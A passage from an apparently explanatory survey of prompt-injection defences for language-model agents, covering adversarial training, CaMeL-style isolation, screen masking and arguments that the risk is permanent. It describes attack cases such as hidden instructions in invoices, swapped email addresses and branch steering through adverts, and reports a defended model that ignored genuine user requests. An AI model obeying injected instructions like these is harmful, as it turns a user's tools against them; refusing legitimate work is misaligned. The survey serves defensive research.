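At the start *p* equals *q*, so the bracket is zero, σ is one half and the loss is about 0.69. Suppose training leaves the probability of the preferred answer unchanged but makes the rejected one e³⁰ (about ten trillion) times less likely. The bracket is then 30, σ(3) is about 0.95 and the loss falls to about 0.05. Factors of this size are normal because the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

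The most effective automated attack succeeded in 1% of cases against a version of Mistral trained with SecAlign and 8% against a version of Llama 3, compared with 27% and 45% after StruQ training. General usefulness did not fall. However, the test of usefulness consisted of single questions and answers, and Chen and colleagues found in *Meta-SecAlign* that the same recipe had crippled a larger model as an agent. Their results for Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, include the AgentDojo and WASP tests:

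| Measure | Undefended | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| WASP tasks completed, no attack | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% |
| Automated text-search attacks that succeeded | 98.1% | 53.8% | 47.1% |

SecAlign's perfect security score on AgentDojo is weak evidence of security, because an agent that completes only 6% of its tasks gives an attacker hardly anything to hijack. SecAlign's training always put the injected sentence in the same position, so the model learned to ignore any instruction there, including a real user's request, and sometimes returned nothing. Meta-SecAlign varies the position and takes its training answers from the undefended model, so it doesn't learn to imitate an older model's style. The increase in completed tasks over the undefended model's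 59.8% is specific to this Llama model. On Qwen3.6-27B, a newer open model, the share of completed tasks fell slightly, from 89.7% to 87.6%.

In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) found that the loss itself sets a low standard. It rewards the model in training for being less likely to answer the question about dinosaurs than the reference model, which is undefended and therefore likely to answer it. SecPO instead computes *q* with the injected sentence removed from the context. A model that never saw the question would almost never mention that dinosaurs are extinct, so the model in training has to match a much lower probability. The change also gives more weight to examples where the injection most affected the undefended model's output.

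The method combines the new loss with adversarial training, in which an automated attacker tries up to 240 candidate injections for each example and the model trains on the strongest. When Qwen3.6-27B was trained this way, an attacker with 800 attempts per AgentDojo task succeeded on 8.8% of tasks, compared with 78.8% when the model was trained with Meta-SecAlign. Its scores on nine tests of usefulness did not drop noticeably. Although the training used only text, the model also resisted adaptive attacks through images, which had succeeded against the Meta-SecAlign version.

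*SecOPD* (2026) trains a model on its own answers to contaminated inputs instead of on pairs of answers. The model learns from a teacher that is given the clean input, which provides more detailed feedback than a single judgment of the whole answer. One adaptive attack succeeded 9.0% of the time against Qwen3.6-27B trained this way, compared with 94.0% with Meta-SecAlign, and usefulness fell by at most a few percentage points.

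Even within text, training may not carry over from one channel to another. *TRACER* (Mishra, Lahlou and Lukas, 2026) found that the same attack succeeded 18% of the time as a follow-up message and 53% of the time in a retrieved document. By varying the channel during training, the researchers cut the success rate through retrieved documents from 65.5% to 6.1%, on a small model doing school mathematics. They concluded that developers must train and test on every channel they intend to use. If training does not carry over between two kinds of text, developers can hardly assume that training on email will protect against instructions in scanned letters.

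### Training against an automated attacker

*IH-Challenge* used a fixed model as the attacker. OpenAI has since trained the attacker too. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes self-play in which an attacking model and several defending models improve against each other.

Each round starts with an ordinary task, such as answering a question from someone's email. The software picks one piece of outside content that the attacker may change, for example the body of a message, and gives the attacker a goal, such as obtaining private data. The attacker tests versions on the defender and submits one. The software rejects any version that alters something a real outsider could not control. The defender then continues its task. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal, and the defender earns one if it resists and still completes the task. Without that last condition,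 the defender could score well by refusing to do anything. Several defenders take part because an attacker facing only one tended to settle on a narrow class of attacks.

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that the company produced attacks using computing on the scale of its largest post-training runs, then used them to train GPT-5.6. To test whether the model could resist attacks unlike those it had trained on, Wallace and colleagues trained it on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept some kinds of task out of training. On these tests, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks.

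OpenAI also gives a much better figure, a failure rate of 0.05%, but for direct injections rather than indirect ones like the invoice. The company reports that the model's general abilities did not decline and that it did not start refusing legitimate requests.

The training also included images, but not audio. In some rounds the attacker could use an image generator to change part of a web page that the defender saw as a screenshot, or to replace a retrieved document with a picture. The picture had to keep the facts the user needed so that the defender could still complete its task.

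Anthropic took a similar approach with Claude Opus 4.5. It used reinforcement learning on simulated web content containing injected instructions, and rewarded the model for recognising them and refusing to comply.

This approach gives developers some advantages over attackers. OpenAI noted in a 2025 account of its work on ChatGPT Atlas, a browser agent, that its own attacker can read the defender's private reasoning. Outsiders never see that reasoning, so OpenAI's attacker may find a weakness before they do. Wallace and colleagues also expect each more robust model to give the next attacker better practice, and that attacker to help strengthen the next model. They still write that robustness "remains far from solved".

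### Marking the data inside the network

All these methods rely on the model to infer from the surrounding tokens whether a word belongs to an instruction or to data. The word's embedding, the list of numbers that first represents it, is the same in both cases. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changes the embedding itself. It splits each data token's embedding into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by 90 degrees, so that (*a*, *b*) becomes (−*b*, *a*), while leaving instruction tokens unchanged. The rotation preserves the lengths and angles that relate data words to one another, but makes data distinguishable from instructions starting at the network's first layer. An outsider who controls a file's wording cannot undo the rotation, because the software applies it according to where the file came from.

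The ASIDE paper fine-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families on about 52,000 ordinary examples with no attacks, so that any gain would come from the design. For comparison, it fine-tuned the same models with standard embeddings and text markers around the data. The main test puts an unrelated instruction in either the prompt or the data, and scores a model highly if it obeys the instruction only in the prompt. ASIDE raised that score by 12 to 44 percentage points. Average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one collection of indirect injections and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. Usefulness was mostly unchanged, though one of two measures fell for Mistral.

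An earlier method, instructional segment embedding, adds a learned set of numbers to each token according to its source. Zverev and colleagues found that it gave little or no protection on average. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* reports that the method mainly changes how readily the model refuses and has less effect on how accurately the model resolves conflicts. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* summarises another method, FocalLoRA, which looks for the parts of a network that respond to conflicting instructions and trains only those.

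ASIDE tests single exchanges in text, not agents that work through many steps. The rotation could mathematically be applied to image patches too, since they also enter a model as lists of numbers, but this remains to be tested.

Meta-SecAlign, SecPO and ASIDE also depend on the application to label correctly which parts of the input to trust. If a request labels the supplier's PDF as the bookkeeper's own message, as the developers' sample requests do, a model that follows instructions in the PDF is behaving as trained.

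### Probabilities and guarantees

The main objection is that training makes a model less likely to follow an instruction in, for example, an invoice, but doesn't guarantee that it won't. Even on an example the model has seen many times, the loss approaches zero without reaching it. Sending commands and data separately, by contrast, stops SQL injection whatever the data contains.

The more serious difficulty is that the attacker chooses the input. Ideally, a defender would find the weights that minimise

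E[ max *L* ],

where the maximum is the loss on the worst input an attacker could supply for a given task, and E is the average over tasks. Chen and colleagues acknowledged in *SecAlign* that they could not compute this maximum in reasonable time, and used simple ready-made attacks instead. SecPO and GPT-Red search much harder. But the worst attack that a search finds may be milder than the worst one that exists, and 240 attempts by the defender say little about what an attacker will find with 10,000. Meta-SecAlign illustrates the gap. On Qwen3.6-27B it held AgentDojo's fixed attacks to 2.2%, but the attacker with 800 attempts per task succeeded on 78.8%.

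Those who favour training can reply that a low enough rate of successful attacks may be acceptable, as it is with human staff. A clerk can fall for a forged invoice even after fraud-prevention training, but firms still employ clerks because fraud is rare, most losses are bearable and the work is worth more than the losses. By that standard, an assistant only needs to be about as hard to deceive as the person who would otherwise read the invoice. Anthropic's stated aim of agents that handle high-value tasks "without significant prompt injection risk" also allows for some remaining risk.

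The acceptable success rate for an attack depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 1%, an attacker who sends 100 malicious invoices has a 63% chance of at least one success. At 0.05%, the chance is about 5%, but it rises to 39% with 1,000 invoices. Anthropic itself writes that a 1% rate "still represents meaningful risk".

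Real attempts are not independent, which makes the comparison with staff less reassuring. An assistant that reads each invoice in a fresh context will not become suspicious after 100 strange ones, as a clerk probably would. Every copy of a model also has the same weights, so an attack that someone has perfected in private may work on thousands of customers at once, whereas clerks at different firms make different mistakes. The reply is therefore strongest where attempts are few or require substantial resources and a mistake is easy to reverse, and weaker for a mailbox that anyone can write to.

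Even the developers that put the most effort into training models to ignore instructions in data do not rely on that training alone. Anthropic adds classifiers that scan incoming content, and OpenAI lists layered safeguards and real-time monitoring alongside its training.

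## The view that the separation must be enforced outside the model

Even after training, the model's output determines what happens to an instruction in an invoice. The alternative is to assume that the output will sometimes be wrong and use ordinary software to control what untrusted input may influence. Willison (2025) argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that "in application security 99% is a failing grade", because an attacker only has to find the remaining 1%.

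In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues from Google, IBM, ETH Zurich and other institutions turned this into a design principle. The principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so they ask which narrower agents can.

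This approach suits many file formats because the software assigns trust according to where a file came from, regardless of whether an instruction is in a PDF's text layer, its page image or a recording.

### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023) introduced the basic design in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never sees outside content. A quarantined model reads outside content and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, sits between them.

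When the bookkeeper asks for a summary of the invoice, the privileged model requests the file. The controller fetches it and stores the contents under a name such as $VAR1. The privileged model then requests a summary of $VAR1, and the controller gives the real text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as $VAR2. The privileged model then has the controller display $VAR2. The privileged model has handled only the two names. If the instruction in the invoice takes over the quarantined model, the attacker still can't use that model to send anything.

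Willison allowed one exception. If the quarantined model only has to choose from a fixed list of categories, the controller can pass the answer to the privileged model after checking that it is on the list.

He also called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build, and a single programming mistake that lets outside text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. It also assumes that everything the user types is trustworthy, although an attacker may persuade the user to paste in malicious text.

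*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes another weakness. In its example, a user asks an assistant to send a document to Bob, whose address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to extract the address, and an instruction planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then follows the plan exactly and sends the document to the attacker.

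### How CaMeL blocks the message

Their system, CaMeL, keeps the two models and adds a record of where every value came from. Suppose the bookkeeper asks her assistant to send the supplier's payment record to the contact address on the invoice. The privileged model sees only this request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python:

```
invoice = read_file("invoice.pdf")
address = ask_quarantined("Find the contact address", invoice, EmailAddress)
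record  = read_file("supplier_payments.xlsx")
send_email(to=address, attachment=record)
```

An interpreter, also ordinary software, runs the program line by line. At the second line, it gives the invoice to the quarantined model and accepts only an answer formatted as an email address. It labels each line's result with who could have influenced it and who may read it.

A derived value inherits the restrictions of all its inputs. In the notation of Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, a Microsoft paper on the same idea, if the software computes *y* from *x*₁ to *xₙ*, then

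label(*y*) = label(*x*₁) ⊔ label(*x*₂) ⊔ … ⊔ label(*xₙ*)

The join of two or more labels, written ⊔, is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as each of them. For integrity there are two labels, and trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted. For confidentiality, the label is the set of people who may read the value, and the join keeps only those who appear in every set. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document and Ben, Cara and Dan may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a text that combines them. A model's answer gets the join of the labels on everything in its context, because the software can't determine which words influenced the answer and so treats every word as an input.

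In the bookkeeper's program, the invoice and the address taken from it are untrusted. The payment record is trusted, but only the bookkeeper and the firm's owner may read it. Before running the last line, the interpreter checks a policy. Willison's example policy permits an email only if the recipient is trusted. The address is untrusted, so the interpreter stops the email or asks the bookkeeper to approve it. A confidentiality policy would also stop the email, because the outside recipient isn't allowed to read the payment record.

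The check would also stop the message if the address were the supplier's real one, because the label shows only that the address came from the invoice, not whether it belongs to an attacker. The original attack, in which the bookkeeper only asks for a summary, fails even earlier, because a program for summarising a file has no line that sends mail and nothing in the PDF can add one.

Willison called CaMeL the first defence he had seen that claimed strong guarantees, and he liked that it didn't rely on more AI. CaMeL may also improve privacy. The quarantined model has the easier job, so a firm might be able to run a smaller model for it on its own computer. The company that runs the privileged model would then never see the firm's files.

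The drawback is that somebody must write and maintain a policy for each tool. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge this, along with the risk that users will tire of approving exceptions. Willison admitted that after two decades in application security he still hadn't fully worked out the permission system of Amazon's cloud. A small firm's bookkeeper is unlikely to do better, so she would depend on the vendor's defaults.

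### Narrower designs

Many applications don't need an interpreter that tracks every value. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns and apply them to ten case studies. The six include the two-model arrangement and "code, then execute", which CaMeL uses.

| Pattern | What it forbids | Case studies it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Returning an action's results to the model, which only picks from a fixed list | File assistant, customer service chatbot |
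| Plan, then execute | Letting outside content change the list of tool calls | File assistant, database queries, email and calendar |
| Map-reduce | Letting a model that reads one outside item use harmful tools or pass on unchecked text | File assistant, product recommendations, CV screening |
| Dual LLM | Showing outside content to the planner, or giving tools to the reader | File assistant, email and calendar, bookings, CV screening, software engineering |
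| Code, then execute | Letting outside content change the program | Email and calendar, bookings |
| Context minimization | Keeping the user's prompt in the context when the model writes its answer | Customer service, medication leaflet and medical diagnosis chatbots |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate map-reduce with invoices. An agent has to find this month's invoices among a firm's files and email them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and answers only yes or no to whether it is an invoice. Software collects the matching files, and another model writes and sends the email. A malicious file may be counted as an invoice, but its author could achieve the same by sending a real invoice. The malicious file can't make the agent search other files or change the recipient.

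Context minimization addresses direct injection. If a customer tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount, the system turns the request into a database query and removes the customer's words before the model writes the reply.

The patterns make agents more secure by making them less general. An agent that can only sort files into invoices and other files is easy to secure because it can do so little. Only one of the six patterns applied to the software engineering agent, which needs to read documentation and code from many sources.

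An agent without a fixed plan can still have a fixed check on its outgoing requests. *The Cognitive Firewall* (Lan and Kaul, 2026) describes a browser agent whose requests must go to an approved site and, if the user only asked for information, must not change anything. Two stages of screening come before this check, and the complete system let 0.88% of attacks succeed in a test with 1,000 malicious samples. In the bookkeeper's case, the rule against changes would stop a message to an attacker, but a list of approved sites alone would not, because the message leaves through the same mail service as every other message.

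### The price in finished tasks

CaMeL writes its whole program before it reads anything, while Microsoft's FIDES plans one step at a time and looks at results as they arrive. When a tool returns something with a more restrictive label than the context's, the software stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool, ask an isolated model about it, or open it. Opening an untrusted variable makes the whole context untrusted, and the policy then blocks consequential actions such as payments.

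FIDES can also take the form of an answer into account. A yes or no carries one bit, which is too little to contain an instruction, as a free-text answer could. A policy may therefore let an agent act on a yes-or-no answer to "Do these emails contain a meeting request?" even though the emails are untrusted.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack goals, using GPT-4o. With no policy checks, an ordinary agent let 152 attacks through and FIDES let 21 through. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. The checks reduced the share of tasks that the agents completed when nobody was attacking:

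| Tasks completed, no attack | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Enforcement lowered the average completion rate across the four settings from 84% to 42% with the ordinary agent and to 50% with FIDES. Some of the loss came from the model, which confused variable names or made unnecessary calls. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. GPT-4o and o1 are both old, and newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes.

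A better model cannot complete tasks that the policy is meant to block. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, so the policy stops the payment. "Pay this invoice" is the same kind of task, and the one a bookkeeper would most like to hand over. Costa and colleagues call a task data-dependent if the right steps depend on what the agent finds. They counted 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks as data-dependent, but over 40% of its banking and Slack tasks.

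In this test, Costa and colleagues marked a type of field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. A firm deploying a real system doesn't know which fields attackers will use, so it must either label more of its data as untrusted, and complete fewer tasks, or risk trusting a field that an attacker uses.

### Correct actions, false information

All these designs limit which actions outside content can cause, but they don't make the content true or ensure that a model reads it correctly. Costa and colleagues point out that an email could make the isolated model return an empty summary, which FIDES would then pass on without breaking any rule.

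The invoice could do the same to the bookkeeper. Its hidden text might lead the quarantined model to report the wrong amount or omit a change in the bank details. FIDES treats showing text to the user as harmless, so it applies no check, and the bookkeeper then makes the payment herself. A blurred scan could cause the same errors without an attacker. Training, by contrast, can protect the summary from hidden instructions too.

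False information matters even more when the agent, and not a person, acts on it.

### Agents that operate a screen

A computer-use agent receives a screenshot, chooses where to click or what to type, and then looks at the screen again. This lets it use programs that have only a graphical interface, but it removes two things that CaMeL relies on. A tool called `send_email` always sends email, whereas a click at a given position might open a menu or delete a file, depending on what is there. To find out what is there, the agent has to look at a screenshot that may include a stranger's message or an advertisement.

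In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tried having a privileged model plan without ever seeing the screen. The model writes a complete program in advance, with branches for every situation it can anticipate, such as a cookie notice or a browser that is already open. While the program runs, a quarantined vision model describes the screen, a fixed query checks the description against the conditions in the plan, and the interpreter picks the matching branch.

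Such plans are long. On AgentDojo, CaMeL plans averaged 52 lines and 5 tool calls. On OSWorld, a collection of tasks in ordinary desktop programs, the new plans averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, and about half of the steps were fallbacks that a given run never used. Of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without isolation, it completed 28% with isolation on a single attempt. Counting a task as done if any of five attempts worked raised this to 57%, but a real user would need to know which attempt had worked. A version based on FIDES, which consults the planner at every step, did about as well on another set of 60 tasks, but its token overhead was 29.6 times, compared with 1.88 times for the CaMeL version.

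A picture on the screen can influence which branch of the plan the interpreter takes, although it can't add a step. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They showed that misleading material in an advertisement could make the vision model report something false and the program click where the attacker wanted. They tried two cross-checks, one against the page's underlying code and one by a second vision model, and found attacks that evaded each.

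Several later designs let the planner see part of the screen. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) covers everything on a web page that the site owner can't vouch for, such as reviews and comments, with labelled placeholders. The agent still sees the menus and buttons. To get information from behind a placeholder, it asks a quarantined model and specifies whether the answer should be a yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a list.

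On ten test websites with 100 tasks, masking left the completion rate essentially unchanged and raised the typical cost per task by between 5% and 84%, depending on the model and the type of task. About 15% of tasks cost less, perhaps because the agent saw less clutter. None of the attacks from WASP succeeded, even when strengthened. On a working copy of GitLab, a code-sharing site, the agent still completed most tasks but couldn't answer questions such as what new feature a user had requested, because the answer is free text. When a user could approve such text, the agent completed those tasks too.

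Typed answers can still be wrong. If an agent checks whether each item in a list is the one the user wants, an attacker who controls one item may be able to get a yes for that item. Nikolić and colleagues found such cases when they tried to defeat their own system.

*Prismata* (2026) also confines web agents on pages with outside content, but it works only with text and covers only attacks that need more privileges than the user's task does.

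### Planning one step at a time

Google's proposal from October 2026 combines masking with a small program for every step. *Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop owner who asks an agent to copy a customer's review into a product's description. The review contains an instruction to paste the text into the title instead.

The software first masks the review. A model that sees only the masked page writes a program for the next action, which is to fetch the text of the review and type it into the description field. An isolated model then reads the review, and the software stores the text under a name, without showing it to the planner. Another model finds the description field, again on the masked page. Only then does the software insert the text. In symbols, if *t* is the trusted part of the screen and *u* the untrusted part, the action is

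*a* = *f*( *t*, *e*(*u*) )

where *e* determines what the agent may extract from the untrusted part and *f* determines how it may use the result. The model fixes both before anything reads *u*, so the review can change what the agent types but not where.

Finding the field on a masked page matters because an agent can follow a correct plan and still act on the wrong target. When Choudhary and colleagues attacked the earlier CaMeL design on a forum task, the agent followed its program exactly but downvoted the wrong post in four of five runs. The program used a vision model to locate the button, and that model was given the unmasked screen.

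On 400 tasks from WebArena, a set of working copies of websites, Secure-CUA completed 53.6%, compared with 55.1% for an unprotected agent and 13.2% for the CaMeL design. It used about 10% more tokens than the unprotected agent and took roughly three times as long. The effect on task completion varied widely by model. On all four sites, Gemini 3.8 Flash completed more tasks with the protection than without it, while Claude Opus 5's completion rate fell by up to 13.4 percentage points on a single site.

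Choudhary and colleagues ran these tests without attackers, because the design rules out unauthorised influence as long as its assumptions hold. One assumption is that all hostile content carries the right label, and the researchers wrote the labelling rules by hand. The guarantee therefore extends to an unfamiliar website only if a person or program can label its content correctly.

### Labelling the screen and checking values

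In *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) start from a blank screen and reveal only what their rules identify as trusted. A model proposes the rules from the structure of a page or program, with the text removed so that it can't influence the model. If the rules miss something trusted, the agent loses some information but isn't exposed to an attack.

On 160 screens that Seip and colleagues had labelled by hand, this method left no untrusted free text visible, but it also hid more than half of the trusted content. On the web pages among those screens, the automatic labelling from the masking paper left between 37% and 44% of untrusted free text visible. Nikolić and colleagues had reported that this labelling missed only 0% to 8.5% of untrusted groups of elements on three websites. The two papers count different things, and Seip and colleagues use a broader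 definition of untrusted content, so the figures don't directly contradict each other.

The SA-CUA system also checks values before the agent acts on them. Software compares an address found in an email with the user's contact book, and the name of a program to install with the user's request, a trusted registry or information the planner already had. Whatever supplies the expected value has no access to the value the agent found, so an attacker can make the check fail but can't persuade the agent to accept a bad value.

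This is a stronger protection than Secure-CUA's. If a program written by Secure-CUA copies an account number from an invoice into a payment form, nothing in its guarantee prevents the number from being false. SA-CUA would need another source that confirms it. With the open model Qwen3.8-27B as planner, Seip and colleagues measured how much the extra protection costs:

| Test | Attacks that succeeded, unprotected | Tasks completed, unprotected | Tasks completed, CaMeL design | Tasks completed, SA-CUA |
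|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments and votes on websites | 4.8% | 81.7% | 61.1% | 88.9% |
| Attacks presented as part of the task | 46.2% | 95.4% | 18.5% | 86.2% |
| Attacks that substitute a false value | 43.6% | 53.4% | 18.8% | 50.9% |
| Desktop tasks, no attack | – | 58.3% | 8.3% | 30.6% |
| Web tasks, no attack | – | 90.9% | 9.1% | 50.5% |

The attack column gives the share of scenarios in which the agent failed to resist in at least one of three runs. No attack succeeded against either protected design. SA-CUA did well on the attack tests, for which the group had built its checks, but completed only about half as many of the ordinary tasks as the unprotected agent. Many of these tasks required acting on information that nothing else could confirm. SA-CUA also used 7.5 times as many tokens with GPT-5.6 Luna as planner, or 4.2 times with caching.

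Seip and colleagues give the example of a request to find and buy a laptop that meets some condition, when only the seller's description shows whether a laptop meets it. They also note that their system does not protect confidentiality, so the agent could still reveal something private in a public post.

They then gave ten of their hardest tasks to Claude models through Anthropic's standard interface, which includes safety classifiers but no masking. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten attacks and completed all ten tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 failed twice, both times by sending a sales report to an impostor with a similar address. Ten fixed attacks are weak evidence of how a model would do against an attacker who keeps trying. Still, for someone who uses the strongest model, half of the ordinary tasks is a lot to give up to fix a weakness that this small test didn't find.

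### Requiring evidence for what a picture shows

Masking controls what a planner sees, but some component still has to read the invoice. *Hallucination as Exploit* (Zhang, Zheng and Yang, 2026) treats a false reading as a security problem whether or not an attacker caused it. An agent that wrongly believes an invoice names an approved supplier may pay it without having followed any instruction in the document.

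In this design, a model may propose an action, but its description of the screen doesn't count as evidence. Each type of action has a list of conditions that must hold. For an email, the recipient must be trusted, the user must have intended the content, and the attachment must be allowed. Separate programs check these conditions using character recognition, the page's code and the description the system provides for screen readers. They issue certificates that record what they found and where. A fixed rule then determines whether to allow the action, block it or ask the user.

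This does not eliminate errors, but it makes them measurable. The probability that a false claim gets an action approved is at most

δ₁ + δ₂ + Σ ε*ₚ*

Here δ₁ is the chance that the list omits a fact that matters, δ₂ is the chance that a programming error bypasses the rule, and ε*ₚ* is the chance that a checker certifies the false fact *p*. If two required facts are false and each has a 1% chance of being certified anyway, together they add at most 2%.

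Across 12 tools, the initial lists contained only 46% of the necessary facts, and reached 100% after a repair process that ended with an expert's approval. The checkers also needed repairs. In tests with 17 kinds of attack, 15% of attempts got past the original checkers and none of 1,700 got past the repaired ones. Zhang and colleagues made the repairs in response to this testing, so the second result is weak evidence about other kinds of attack. In a separate trial of 200 complete tasks, the system carried out no unsafe action, which puts the true rate below about 2.7% with 95% confidence.

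Without cross-checking by several checkers, 40% of the attacks that relied on a false belief got through. Cross-checking helps only if an attacker can't control all the checkers' sources. For example, a supplier who writes a PDF controls both its text layer and its page images, so agreement between the two doesn't show that an account number in the file is right. To verify the number, the software needs a source outside the file, such as the firm's own record of the supplier's bank details.

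## The view that the risk is permanent and must be limited

Training leaves some risk, and strict controls outside the model block useful work such as paying an invoice. Some security specialists conclude that outsiders will always be able to deceive an assistant that reads their files, so builders should concentrate on limiting the damage a deceived assistant can do.

### Why databases were easier to fix

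The best-known argument for this view is David C's December 2025 post for the National Cyber Security Centre. It starts from SQL injection, the attack that gave prompt injection its name. A database engine carries out commands, and it stores data or uses it in queries. Programmers can keep commands and data apart with a parameterised query, in which they send the command with placeholders and the engine treats whatever a visitor typed as a value for a placeholder. If a visitor types a command into a name field, the engine searches for a customer with that text as their name.

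A language model has no such difference because it predicts the next token from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C describes detecting attacks, training models to prefer instructions over data, and marking the data as attempts to "overlay a concept of 'instruction' and 'data'" on a technology without one. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated the way SQL injection can be.

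David C prefers to compare the model to a confused deputy, a program that is made to use its privileges for someone who lacks them. In the textbook case, a compiler (a program that turns source code into working software) has permission to write to a billing file. A user without that permission names the billing file as the compiler's output file, and the compiler overwrites the bills. Programmers can fix this by making the compiler use the user's own permissions for any file the user names, which works because the compiler can identify which file names came from the user. A language model can't reliably identify where a request came from, so David C calls it "inherently confusable".

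Designers should therefore assume the worst case, in which an attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use. If a firm can't tolerate the risk that remains after its precautions, the task may not suit a language model.

The post also compares the risk to SQL injection, which became known in the 1990s, peaked around 2010, and became rare only after a decade of data leaks led to better defaults. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build language models into most of their software.

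### OpenAI's comparison with social engineering

Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about the company's browser agent. It stated that prompt injection, much like online scams and social engineering (manipulating people into giving away information or access), is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI still expected the real-world risk to fall. Its stated goal is an agent that people can trust as they would "a highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend".

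OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) reported that the most effective attacks on real products had come to resemble social engineering, using a plausible business reason instead of a blunt command. Detecting such a message is the same problem as detecting a lie, and a filter often has to do it without the necessary context.

OpenAI suggests treating an agent like a customer service clerk, who works for an employer but deals with people who may be lying. The employer gives the clerk rules but also caps refunds, which limits how much one successful lie can cost. OpenAI advises developers to build the controls they would put on a human in the same job.

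David C and OpenAI are both pessimistic, but for different reasons, which have different implications for the future. If the problem is that models mix instructions with data, a new architecture might fix it. That wouldn't prevent deception, because a false statement that a supplier has switched banks isn't an instruction. But a capable model can get better at spotting lies, and OpenAI expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist social engineering better than a human does, though it may be too expensive for many uses.

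### What a missing boundary rules out

David C's premises support the conclusion that the design of current models can't guarantee they will ignore instructions in the invoice, but they don't establish how often the models will fail. A language model has no built-in boundary between English and French either, yet it rarely mixes them up. That comparison is slightly too favorable, because nobody spends months searching for sentences that make a model answer in the wrong language. Still, the failure rate has to be measured, and it has been falling. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in the company's automated tests, up from 96.23%.

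The premises also describe only the model, not the whole product. CaMeL, for example, puts the boundary in the software around the model. Not all researchers consider the question about models settled, either. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists the separation of instructions from data, "if attainable", as a key research problem, and notes that the problem extends to images, video and audio.

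Several groups have tried to replace the informal argument with a proof. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, start with how well anyone could tell trusted from untrusted content by looking at the numbers inside a model. If both kinds are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

*P* = ½ (1 − *TV*)

where *TV*, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of numbers are. It is 0 if trusted and untrusted content produce the same distribution and 1 if the distributions never overlap. The error is zero only in the second case. Standard word embeddings clearly do overlap, since they ignore who wrote the word. For the deeper layers, where the model has taken context into account, Pant and colleagues assume some overlap and don't prove it. Even then the formula sets no floor, since a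 distance of 0.98 gives an error of 1% and a distance of 0.9998 gives 0.01%.

Their main theorem concerns a stricter property. If an outsider re-encodes a text without changing its meaning, the probabilities of the model's consequential decisions, such as whether to call a tool, must stay exactly the same. They prove that no mechanism inside a model of this type can guarantee this, because finite training can't cover the endless ways of encoding the same text.

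This property is an odd measure of safety. A model would violate it if a new encoding raised the chance of sending the bookkeeper's files from one in a billion to two in a billion, but would satisfy it by following the invoice's instructions every time, however the attacker encoded them. The theorem also doesn't cover systems that process trusted and untrusted content separately or leave decisions about tools to an external policy engine.

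Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, consider a wrapper that rewrites each prompt before the model reads it. They show that it can't have all of these properties:

- Similar prompts get similar rewrites.
- Safe prompts pass through unchanged.
- Every rewritten prompt leads to a response that scores below a fixed danger threshold.

The short proof uses a series of safe prompts that get ever closer to the threshold. The wrapper leaves each of them unchanged, so it must also leave unchanged the prompt they approach, which lies exactly on the threshold. The group checked the mathematics in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

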